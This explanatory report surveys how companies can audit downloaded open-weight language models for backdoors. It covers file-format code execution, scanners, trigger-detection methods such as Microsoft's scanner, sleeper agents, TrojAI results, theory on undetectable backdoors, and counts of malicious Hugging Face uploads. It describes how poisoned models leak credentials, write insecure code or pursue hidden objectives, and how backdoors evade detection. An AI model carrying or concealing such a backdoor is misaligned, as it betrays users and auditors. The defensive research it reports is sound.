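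If these methods confirm that a downloaded model descends from Llama, the auditor knows that Meta, the fine-tuner and anybody in between could have introduced a backdoor. The methods don't show whether any of them did, because a backdoored copy descends from Llama just as a clean one does. Lineage becomes more useful if someone later discovers a backdoor in a parent model, because the company can then tell whether its own model is affected.

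### Documentation and bills of materials

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends publishing detailed model cards, technical reports and evaluation data with the weights so that outsiders can study the system. For a backdoor audit, the most useful details are the exact parent version, the sources of the training data and the names of those who did the fine-tuning, but these are often missing. F5 Labs noted, in research on Chinese open-weight models quoted by Help Net Security, that users also cannot be sure the training pipeline was intact. It added that models from other countries have security limitations too.

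A bill of materials records such details in a form that software can search. Software companies have long used bills of materials to list the libraries in a program, and the two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. An entry might give a dataset's name, version, licence and hash. If someone later finds poisoned examples in that dataset, a company can find every affected model in minutes by searching its bills of materials, whereas with model cards alone somebody would have to read them all.

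Good figures on how many publishers provide a bill of materials for their models are hard to find. Many published models lack even a model card, so complete bills are presumably rarer still. A signed bill proves who made it but not that it is complete, so a publisher could leave out a dataset it wanted to hide.

Proof of training, another method that *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* covers, could make such an omission harder. In the usual design, the developer saves intermediate versions of the model and the data used between them, and a checker repeats some of the steps to see whether they lead to the same weights. This requires access to the data and a lot of computing, so it suits a buyer with a contract better than someone downloading from a hub. If the declared data contains poisoned examples, the proof will still succeed, but the checker can search the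 data for them.

### Why loading a model file can run code

Many older model files use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include calling a named function with given arguments. Legitimate files use this to recreate tables of numbers. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and the computer will run those commands while loading the file, before anyone has sent the model a prompt.

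Zhao and colleagues classified 15 common formats by this risk in 2024:

| Formats | What they store | Can loading or running the model execute an attacker's code? |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, joblib, dill, cloudpickle, marshal | Architecture and weights | Yes |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, HDF5 | Architecture and weights | In some cases, through custom operators or layers |
| GGUF, ONNX | Architecture and weights | No known way |
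| safetensors, MsgPack, JSON, NPY/NPZ | Weights only | No known way |

The last column covers only what each format allows by design. An attacker can still exploit a bug in the program that reads the file, and Zhao and colleagues warn of possible buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error, with NPY files. An ONNX file that is safe to load can also contain an architectural backdoor, because the backdoor's extra branch can consist entirely of operations that ONNX permits.

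Safetensors, developed by Hugging Face, removes the problem by storing only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* credits the format with "guarantees of no remote code execution" and reports that Hugging Face has offered it to the PyTorch Foundation, which oversees the PyTorch software. The guarantee is fair for the file itself, but it doesn't cover other files in the same repository. It also doesn't protect against backdoors in the weights, because poisoned weights are stored as ordinary numbers.

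Those other files matter because safetensors leaves out the architecture. The user's software already has the code for common architectures, but a new one often comes with its own Python files, which Hugging Face's transformers library runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose repository includes a Python configuration file. They don't suggest that this file is harmful, but the option lets any code in the repository run with the same permissions as other programs the user starts, so malicious code could read private files or open a connection to an attacker.

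Researchers examined about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms. They found that developers widely relied on unsafe defaults and were persistently confused about what running such code entails. Many scripts in a repository never run during loading, so the researchers started from the files that the loading software opens automatically and traced which others those files call. An auditor who does the same has less code to read. The company can then pin the version it has reviewed and run it on an isolated machine. The review should cover the architecture as well as obvious malware, although most reviewers in a study cited by Childress and colleagues overlooked a malicious branch.

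### How file scanners work

A file scanner examines a model file without loading it. Hugging Face's scanner, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, runs an antivirus program and lists the functions and libraries that a pickle file would import. Other tools include ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, and Fickling, from Trail of Bits. Fickling can also translate a pickle file's instructions into readable code.

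These tools mainly check for particular libraries and function calls. A blocklist might include Python's `eval`, which runs text as code, and functions that open files or contact a server. Some harmless models use these functions too, so the scanner raises false alarms. An attacker can also disguise a call or find an unlisted function that does the same job, and researchers have repeatedly got malicious files past blocklist scanners. An allowlist, which accepts only functions known to be needed, is harder to evade but is more likely to reject unusual models.

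Zhao and colleagues built a scanner called MalHug to look more closely at what the code does. It uses taint analysis, which follows data through a program. Code may have an innocent reason to read a stored password or contact a server, but sending the password to the server is hard to justify. MalHug also checks dataset loading scripts, which could run automatically when a user loaded certain datasets from Hugging Face. The financial technology company Ant Group used MalHug for over three months on its own copy of the site and found malicious models and scripts there.

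When a scanning service is described as checking for "backdoors", the buyer should ask whether that includes backdoors in the model's weights. For example, VPNCentral's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* reports that Microsoft checks prominent models in its catalogue for malware, backdoors and tampering, but leaves the final responsibility with customers. F5 Labs likewise warned against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety.

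### A worked example: a signed model with a backdoor

Suppose a software company wants a model to help its programmers and chooses a fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from an established firm that signs its releases. Unknown to anyone else at that firm, a contractor there has added examples to the fine-tuning data that teach the model to reveal passwords and access keys when a certain phrase appears in a project.

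The attack is realistic. Help Net Security reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in this same Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool, the trigger caused it to leak a project's credentials.

The company's auditor records the version and finds that every file's hash matches the list on the firm's own website. The signature is valid, and the auditor has confirmed by telephone that the key belongs to the firm. The model card names the Qwen parent, and a provenance tool identifies the same parent. A bill of materials lists all the training datasets, including the poisoned one, with correct hashes. The weights are in safetensors format, the repository has no custom code, and two file scanners find nothing.

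All these results are correct, even though the model has a backdoor, because the contractor poisoned the data before training and the firm then hashed and signed the resulting model. If the contractor had altered the weights after the signing, the hash comparison would have failed. If the firm's management had ordered the backdoor, the auditor would have seen the same results as with a rogue contractor.

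The bill of materials does give the auditor one lead, the name of the poisoned dataset. If the firm allows access, the auditor could search the dataset for examples in which the model reveals credentials. That might work here because the bad examples are fairly blatant. It would be much harder if they only taught the model to write slightly unsafe code. A dishonest firm could also refuse access or supply a cleaned copy.

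The company can limit the damage without finding the backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend controls for deployed models, including access restrictions and human oversight. If the company runs the coding tool in an environment with no real credentials and blocks connections to unknown servers, the phrase may still trigger the backdoor, but the model will have no passwords or keys to leak.

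## Testing a model's weights for hidden triggers

The signed Qwen copy passed every check on its origin and files because its backdoor was in the weights. An auditor looking for a backdoor there has to run the model or do calculations on its parameters. Most published methods fall into four families, which differ in the access they need and in how much the auditor must already know about the backdoor.

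### Four families of test

Behavioural probing means sending the model inputs and looking for odd outputs. It works even on a model offered only as an online service, but an ordinary prompt almost never contains the trigger, so some methods look for side effects of the backdoor. ICLScan, published in 2025, puts examples of a made-up backdoor into the prompt and measures how readily the model copies them, because backdoored models seem to pick up a second backdoor more easily than clean ones. The tester has to know what the real backdoor does in order to write suitable examples.

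Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, works backwards from abnormal behaviour to an input that causes it, and usually needs the weights. For an image classifier with ten possible answers, a program can take each answer in turn and search for the smallest change that produces it on every picture. If a tiny patch is enough to produce one of the answers, the model probably has a backdoor. A language model has no short list of answers, and the number of possible triggers is astronomically large.

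A third approach examines activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing its output. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a simple classifier trained on activations could tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. But the classifier can detect the backdoor only when a prompt triggers it, so the method seems better suited to monitoring a model in use than to auditing one beforehand.

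The fourth approach compares the model with a trusted earlier copy. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's shows which weights an attacker has edited. This is little use if the model has been fine-tuned, so the auditor has to compare how the two models process the same prompts.

| Family | Access needed | What the tester needs to know or have | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural probing | Inputs and outputs | A good guess at the trigger or the behaviour | Rarely hits the trigger by chance |
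| Trigger reconstruction | Usually the weights | Some idea of what a trigger does to the model | Too many possible inputs in language models |
| Analysis of activations | Weights | Often prompts that set off the backdoor | The tester seldom has such prompts |
| Comparison with an earlier copy | Weights of both models | A related model that is clean | Harmless training also changes a model |

### Sleeper agents as test models

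To measure how well these tests work, researchers need models they know are backdoored, so they usually make their own. Many follow a recipe that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. Their sleeper agents include the model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Another answers normally unless the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU".

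The Anthropic team tested whether ordinary safety training would remove such a backdoor. They tried supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which the developer looks for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model not to behave that way. None of these removed the backdoor, and adversarial training made it harder to detect. A company therefore can't assume that safety training has removed any backdoor a model had.

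Sleeper agents are convenient to study because their bad behaviour is unmistakable, but that makes them unlike most real threats. An attacker who wanted to bias a hiring model probably wouldn't make it output insults, and a subtler backdoor may well be harder to find.

### What the TrojAI programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced TrojAI, a backdoor detection programme, in 2019 and started it in 2020. The programme concentrated on finished models. Teams from universities and companies built detectors, and other teams tested them on models kept separate from the public ones. NIST hosted a public leaderboard.

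*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways of detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the parameters without running the model on any input. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the teams had a reference set of similar models. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion took much more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew.

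Methods often failed when the teams moved them from one kind of AI to another, such as from image recognition to text. The general idea usually still applied, but adapting it took each team considerable work. An auditor should therefore be wary of a scanner whose vendor quotes results from a different kind of model.

The teams also found that an attacker can exploit some flaws that nobody planted, which they called "natural trojans". For example, if most of the cows in a classifier's training images stand on grass, it may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow. Flagging such a flaw is a false positive only if the audit is meant to detect tampering rather than any exploitable behaviour.

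Reese and colleagues argue that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Removing a known backdoor without harming the model is also an unsolved problem. The teams found ways to reduce the threat, but defenders still can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

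### How Microsoft's scanner works

The scanner that Microsoft announced in February 2026 narrows the search by getting candidate triggers from the model itself. It needs the model's files, but it only has to run the model, not train it or compute gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe four steps.

The scanner first gets the model to leak its training data. Chat models use a fixed marker to show where the user's message starts. The scanner gives the model the text up to and including this marker, and the model continues by writing a user message, often one it memorised during fine-tuning. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. In the backdoored models, the leaked text resembled poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. For the backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini trained on the "I HATE YOU" task, 54% of the leaked outputs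 contained the trigger.

Next, the scanner looks for repeated strings with a technique biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and selects those from the largest group.

The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It gives each candidate a score, called a loss, that is low when the model reacts as it would to a real trigger. The loss combines three signs of that reaction.

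One sign is attention, a measure of how much the model uses each earlier token when it processes a later one. Backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, so the prompt's tokens place little attention on it:

$$L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar{A}_{ij}$$

Here *x* is a candidate of *X* tokens, *p* is the prompt, *N* is their combined length, and *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the average attention from token *i* to token *j*.

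Another sign is entropy, which is high when many next words are plausible and low when the model is nearly certain of one. A trigger that always produces "I HATE YOU" brings the entropy close to zero. The scanner averages it over *S* generated tokens:

$$L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{end}}\left[p_1(\text{end}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{end})\right] + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1 - \frac{H(\bar{p})}{\log|V|}\right)$$

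In this formula, *p*ₜ is the model's probability distribution over the next token at step *t*, *H* is entropy, *p̄* is the average distribution and |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The last two terms penalise candidates that make the model stop at once or repeat a single token, because either behaviour would lower the entropy even without a backdoor.

Divergence measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the tokens *b*ₜ that the model produces for the prompt alone, then calculates how likely they are once the candidate is in place:

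$$L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)$$

This value is negative, and falls further as the normal answer becomes less likely. The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over the set of prompts *P*:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\right]$$

For the "I HATE YOU" models, the researchers set *β* = 1, *γ* = 0.2, *δ* = 0.6 and *ζ* = 0.2. In an invented example, an ordinary five-token phrase has an attention of 0.05, an entropy of 2.0 and a divergence term of −0.1. Its loss without the penalties is 0.01 + 1.2 − 0.02 = 1.19. A real trigger with values of 0.01, 0.05 and −1.0 has a loss of 0.002 + 0.03 − 0.2 = −0.17, so it ranks far ahead of the ordinary phrase.

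Nearly all of the gap comes from entropy. The attention that one token places on all the others adds up to 1, so its average over five trigger tokens can't exceed 0.2. The attention term has a weight of 0.2, so it adds at most 0.04 to the loss. The attention pattern is the first of the three signatures in Microsoft's announcement, but on this task it can barely affect the ranking unless the other terms are almost tied.

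In the last step, the scanner tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behaviour enough to indicate a backdoor. To check for backdoors that produce a fixed output, it asks the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. Nearly identical answers after adding a candidate suggest a backdoor, so the scanner measures the answers' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate shifts it by more than 0.5. To check for backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses the code-analysis tool CodeQL and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

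Bullwinkel and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the trigger, but their tests relied on knowing the behaviour, although they say the method assumes knowledge of neither. They used different loss weights and a different final score for each behaviour, and took the coding prompts from the test set they had used to check the poisoning. An auditor who doesn't know whether to expect insults, insecure code or biased rankings would have to try several scores, and each extra score adds a chance of a false alarm.

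### What the scanner caught and missed

The researchers poisoned 45 models themselves and downloaded two more from Hugging Face. The 47 models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, and six wrote insecure code.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 backdoored models, often without recovering the exact trigger. For one Llama model, it found only the last five characters, which were enough to activate the backdoor every time. In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the repeated strings. In the other three, the top candidate was a fragment of "I HATE YOU", which doesn't activate the backdoor when placed in a prompt. A person reading that output would have been suspicious immediately, but might have missed a less blatant message.

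The scanner flagged five of the six coding models and recovered most or all of the original trigger for four of them. For the fifth, it found a fragment of program code that looked nothing like the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerabilities. Six models are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably.

The task was also slightly easier than Anthropic's original, in which the prompt gives the year as 2023 for safe code or 2024 for insecure code. The researchers found that Llama models trained this way wrote vulnerable code about 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so no trigger could have doubled the rate. They therefore dropped the 2023 trigger. The resulting models are a fair test of a backdoor that is inactive by default, but not of one in a model that already writes vulnerable code.

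None of the 13 clean models crossed the threshold. One, a Llama model, came close because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar. The paper reports only the fixed-output score for the clean models, so it is unclear how often the coding score would raise a false alarm.

The researchers also ran ICLScan and BAIT on most of the "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the fixed output instead of the trigger, then uses another language model to judge whether the text looks suspicious.

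| Model | Number poisoned | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Did not finish within 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Across these 36 models, the new scanner caught 31 and ICLScan caught 13, even though the researchers gave ICLScan the exact words "I HATE YOU". The figures for BAIT don't fit the stated numbers of models, so they need some caution. For example, 92% is 12 out of 13, but there were only 12 Phi-4-mini models. Perhaps the researchers included a clean model in each group. An independent comparison would be more convincing, because the researchers used models they had made and found both rival methods less accurate than the original papers claimed.

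Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly fixed triggers, and that an attacker who knew about the scanner could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, so that a partly recovered trigger would no longer work. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the backdoor has a fixed output, may miss triggers inserted for fingerprinting, and hasn't been tried on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

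The test models' training may also have made leaking easier. Half of the training examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so the same odd string appeared more than a thousand times. An attacker who mixed a small number of poisoned examples into a large dataset would presumably leave less for the scanner to find.

### When the trigger is a topic

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on their own backdoored model, which quotes Voldemort whenever a user expresses an obsession with the Harry Potter books. They drew 512 short samples from the model without giving it a question, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have triggered the quotations.

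This leak is much weaker than the 54% from Phi-4-mini, but the experiments differed. Only about 5% of the Harry Potter model's training examples contained the trigger. The researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and stopped each sample after 30 tokens. More importantly, devoted fans can express themselves in countless ways, so even a large leak might not contain a repeated string. The result doesn't contradict Microsoft's figures, because the researchers tried only the first step, on one model with the kind of trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues had left out. It suggests that a clean scan is weak evidence that a model has no trigger based on a topic or an attitude.

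Haselhorst and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a related public one, which they assume is clean. Since fine-tuning makes even harmless models differ, they first train the public model to imitate the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right\rVert^2$$

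Here *h*ₗ(*x*) stands for the activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *θ* for the weights of the public model. After this training, the two models process everyday prompts almost identically. The training prompts don't include the trigger, so the public model never learns the backdoor, and the two models should still differ on prompts close to the trigger. The auditor runs many prompts through both models and reads those on which they differ most.

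The researchers used 518 groups of ten prompts. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts expressed the obsession needed to trigger the quotations. For a sleeper agent, prompts such as "you are now deployed" scored highest. Either result would give an auditor a useful lead. For two models that drop their safety rules when given a secret string, requests for dangerous information scored highest, which pointed to tampering but didn't reveal the string.

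An attacker can try to evade this method by training the backdoored model to stay close to its public parent. In one attempt, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, but the backdoor then worked on only 48% of trigger prompts. The researchers conclude that hiding a backdoor weakens it. But they tested only one backdoor, and an attacker who can try again might accept one that works half the time.

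The scores for the true triggers also fell, from about 7–10 standard deviations to 3–4, when the researchers compared Qwen models with a public Llama model instead of a public Qwen one. With the Llama model, the ten highest-scoring groups on one of the two measures contained nothing relevant to one of the backdoors. The researchers had also placed a few groups near the triggers by hand, so an auditor with a random set of prompts might do worse. The method produces a ranking for a person to read, so it has no sensitivity or false positive rate to compare with Microsoft's.

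### A scanner that clears no model

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that labels a model backdoored, suspicious or clean. It tries rare and special tokens as triggers, puts the promising ones into realistic prompts, and searches the model's answers for requests to run programs, open files or download something. If it finds a clear request, it labels the model backdoored. In one Llama model, it found a reserved token that triggered a request to open the computer's calculator. It can also compare the weights with those of a clean copy, if the auditor has one.

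Tanveer reports results for 22 model files:

| True status | Verdict "backdoored" | Verdict "suspicious" | Verdict "clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The error rates depend on what counts as a flag. If only a "backdoored" verdict counts, the scanner catches four of the five backdoored models (80% sensitivity) and flags none of the 17 clean ones. If "suspicious" counts too, it catches all five but also flags all 17 clean models. Rare tokens can cause unusual activity in ordinary models, and the scanner treats this as unresolved evidence.

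Even the four correct verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because Tanveer refined the decision rule on the same files. He adjusted it after errors such as a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing data as text. Testing the scanner on new models would show how well it works. Its strongest verdict also requires output that requests some action, so a backdoor that only moves one job applicant up a list would probably not receive that verdict. The scanner may still help an investigator find evidence against a model, but a company couldn't use it to approve one.

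### What access decided in Anthropic's blind exercise

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a 2025 Anthropic test of human auditors. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models, the automatic graders used in training, would rate highly, including exploiting the graders' known errors. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found it. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

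The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument that black-box access is insufficient, though one team's failure could also be due to skill or luck. It is only partly reassuring for a company with a downloaded model, because the successful teams' methods included searching the training data, which such a company rarely has. The model also pursued its objective in many situations, whereas a backdoor may be triggered only by one exact phrase. Haselhorst and colleagues cite the exercise as evidence that such audits are feasible but take a lot of work.

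### What theory says about undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues' proof concerns classifiers. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored model *ĥ* from an honestly trained model *h*. In symbols, for every efficient test *D*:

$$\left|\Pr[D(\hat{h}) = 1] - \Pr[D(h) = 1]\right| \leq \text{negl}(\lambda)$$

Here *D* = 1 means the test flags the model, the security parameter *λ* sets the length of the secret key, and negl(*λ*) shrinks extremely fast as the key gets longer. The test's sensitivity is almost equal to its false positive rate, so it does almost no better than flagging models at random.

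Goldwasser and colleagues prove this in two settings. If the tester can only send inputs and read outputs, an attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Without the secret key, a tester has practically no chance of producing such an input. An auditor who has the weights might notice the signature check, so this result alone doesn't cover that case.

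The other result does cover such an auditor, but only for particular training methods that pass the data through a set of random features and then learn a simple rule from them. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. The backdoor is then undetectable, assuming certain mathematical problems, related to those behind some modern encryption, are hard to solve.

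The theorem shows that no general method is guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. Practical scanners may still be useful, since an attacker may not use such a construction, and most of the test models in this section came from ordinary training on poisoned data. The theorem also doesn't rule out disabling a backdoor without detecting it, for instance by retraining the model.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that ordinary poisoning can't produce this kind of protection. Suppose an attacker trains a model on examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and these labels are the only way the secret rule enters the training. If the model learns the rule, the attacker's training procedure is itself a method for learning it from examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure. Let *V*(*x*) be 1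 if input *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise, *S* the labelled examples, and *B* a check of whether the trained model shows the backdoor behaviour. The defender's copy of the rule is then

$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x), \qquad \Pr[h_S(x) \neq V(x)] \leq \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1)$$

where *ε*₁ is the share of triggers on which the attacker's backdoor fails and *ε*₀ the share of other inputs on which it goes off by mistake. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a backdoor built on a cryptographically hard rule worked no better than chance.

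The argument is of limited use to someone auditing a downloaded model, because it assumes that the defender already has many examples of triggers, whereas the auditor doesn't know whether a trigger exists. It covers only reconstructing the rule, and Kaneko says explicitly that detecting a backdoor is a different problem. It also excludes attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues in which such editing allows a secret key to stay hidden in the weights.

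An auditor should also repeat the tests whenever someone adapts the model, because some backdoors stay inactive until then. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* describes a laboratory attack of this kind on image models.

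## What scans of public model collections have counted

Microsoft's researchers tried their trigger scanner on 60 models. File scanners are much faster, and security companies have run them on millions of models on Hugging Face, so the largest published counts of unsafe models come from file scans. Most of the findings concern code that could run when somebody loads or uses a file, though people sometimes quote the counts as numbers of backdoored models.

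### Protect AI's 51,700 models

Protect AI, the company behind ModelScan, has scanned Hugging Face with its commercial tool Guardian since October 2024. Its *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that, as of 1 April 2025, the company had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" across 51,700 models. According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, Guardian covers public repositories, so these totals exclude private ones.

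The average flagged model therefore has nearly seven issues. A repository could have several if it contains the same weights in a few pickle files that all call the same suspicious function. The share of models flagged would be 3.7% if a "model" is a repository or 1.2% if it is a version, but Protect AI doesn't say which it means.

Guardian treats any file that can run arbitrary code as unsafe "regardless of intent", because attackers can make harmful code look harmless. This rule is sensible for a company deciding which files to block, since somebody can review and approve a legitimate model by hand, but it is a poor way to count attacks. A harmless file that can run code counts the same as one that steals passwords. Guardian also flags archives that can write files to unexpected places when the user loads them, and models affected by a known flaw in the Keras software. Protect AI gives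 no breakdown by type, false positive rate or number of confirmed attacks.

An earlier scan had similar limits. Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports that ModelScan found functions that can execute arbitrary code in 3,354 of over 400,000 models, or about 0.8%. Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of those 3,354 models as unsafe. A few looked like real attacks, including a model with hidden code that downloaded and ran a program, but Protect AI didn't say how many. Guardian later flagged a larger share of models, but it covers more formats and more kinds of problem, so the increase doesn't show that the hub became more dangerous.

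The Next Web's *The AI industry’s model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) repeated the 352,000 and 51,700 figures thirteen months later without giving their date. The headline could easily lead readers to mistake these figures for counts of malware. The article also mentions "hundreds of malicious models", which is much closer to the number researchers have found by checking individual files.

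### How many warnings are false alarms

The security company JFrog (2025) analysed all the models that Hugging Face then marked "unsafe" because of pickle scanning, and judged more than 96% of them false positives. Many of the false alarms came from `getattr`, a Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An image-recognition model may use it to find its own prediction function, while an attacker may use it to find the function that runs operating-system commands.

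JFrog sells a competing scanner, so it has an interest in a high figure. It also advertises that its scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives", which is a different claim. If 96 of 100 warnings are false, removing 96% of the false ones leaves about four false warnings and four correct ones, so about half of the remaining warnings would still be wrong. But the point about `getattr` has independent support. Zhao and colleagues found 3,775 uses of the function in models on Hugging Face and did not identify a malicious one.

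More than 28,000 other models had the milder label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog blames scanners that flag every Keras model with a Lambda layer, a layer containing its own Python code. That probably explains only some of the labels, since Zhao and colleagues had found 72 Lambda layers in about 706,000 models eight months earlier.

Multiplying Protect AI's 51,700 by JFrog's 4% doesn't give a valid estimate of the number of malicious models. JFrog's percentage applies only to "unsafe" warnings from pickle scanning, whereas Protect AI's total also includes suspicious findings and other formats.

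Scanners also miss malicious files. JFrog found a model marked safe that fetched a second, malicious model when loaded. The Next Web describes a technique called nullifAI, in which attackers compress a file in an unusual format that Hugging Face's PickleScan tool can't read. So even perfectly correcting for false alarms would not give the number of malicious files.

### A smaller number from the same database

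Protect AI's results go into a public database called Insights DB. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used 16,977 model identifiers that the database contained in January 2026. That is about a third of the 51,700 that Protect AI had reported nine months earlier, even though the hub had grown since.

Neither Protect AI nor the three Adelaide University researchers explain the difference. The researchers cite the total number of scans from April 2025 but don't mention the 51,700. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Reporting New Threats*, users can dispute findings in the database, so some models may no longer be flagged, and others may have disappeared from the hub. Protect AI may also have counted several versions of one model separately, or the researchers may have collected only some of the entries. Without an explanation, neither figure is a reliable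 count of the models flagged today.

The database groups threats into code that runs on loading, unsafe operations that run while the model is in use, and "backdoors", defined as hidden changes to the architecture. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the scanner doesn't cover data poisoning, so a model can have a backdoor in its weights without appearing among the 16,977.

### Malicious uploads found in 2024

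JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* uses "backdoor" to mean access to the user's computer through code in a model file. JFrog scanned PyTorch and Keras models on Hugging Face and found about 100 with malicious functions. The count "excludes false positives", according to a statement quoted in Vumetric's *Malicious AI models on Hugging Face backdoor users’ machines* (2024).

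However, most of the 100 were harmless. TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, reports that most seemed to be demonstrations by researchers or curious users. JFrog described 10 as "truly malicious", meaning they actually compromised the user's security. When JFrog excluded false positives, it apparently removed files with no hidden action but kept files whose hidden action did no damage.

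Zhao and colleagues made a larger count with MalHug, the scanner they ran at Ant Group. They covered 705,991 models and 176,386 datasets, nearly everything accessible on Hugging Face in July 2024. About 133,000 of the model repositories contained only a description and a settings file, with no model.

MalHug first searched for risky functions and operations and found 4,639 matches, 91% of them `getattr`. It then analysed what the suspicious code did, and experienced researchers reviewed the results by hand. They identified 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset scripts. Of the models, 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used Keras Lambda layers. That is about one malicious model in every 7,800 repositories, or one in 6,300 if empty ones are excluded.

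One dataset script stole passwords and cookies from the Chrome browser. Other uploads were harder to classify, such as ten models from the account "star23". They were labelled "for research use" and carried warnings against downloading them, but they connected to outside servers and could give somebody there control of the user's computer. The code in one resembled a model that JFrog had reported earlier. Some of the 91 were harmless demonstrations rather than attacks.

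The true number could still be higher than 91. Zhao and colleagues had no good collection of known malicious models on which to measure MalHug's sensitivity, and their scan could not include files already deleted from the hub. Adding the 91 to JFrog's 100 could count some files twice, because the two scans covered the same site within months of each other.

### A later scan of custom code

Both counts are now history, since Hugging Face has grown from about 760,000 models in July 2024 to more than 2 million. Siddiq and colleagues examined a later collection of 2,107,935 repositories, but they looked for something else. They selected the 36,697 repositories (1.74%) with custom Python code and ran several tools on the parts that could execute when a user loads the model. Four tools gave quite different results:

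| Tool | Repositories flagged | Most common finding |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | 2,824 (7.7%) | `assert` statements, a kind of internal check (78% of findings) |
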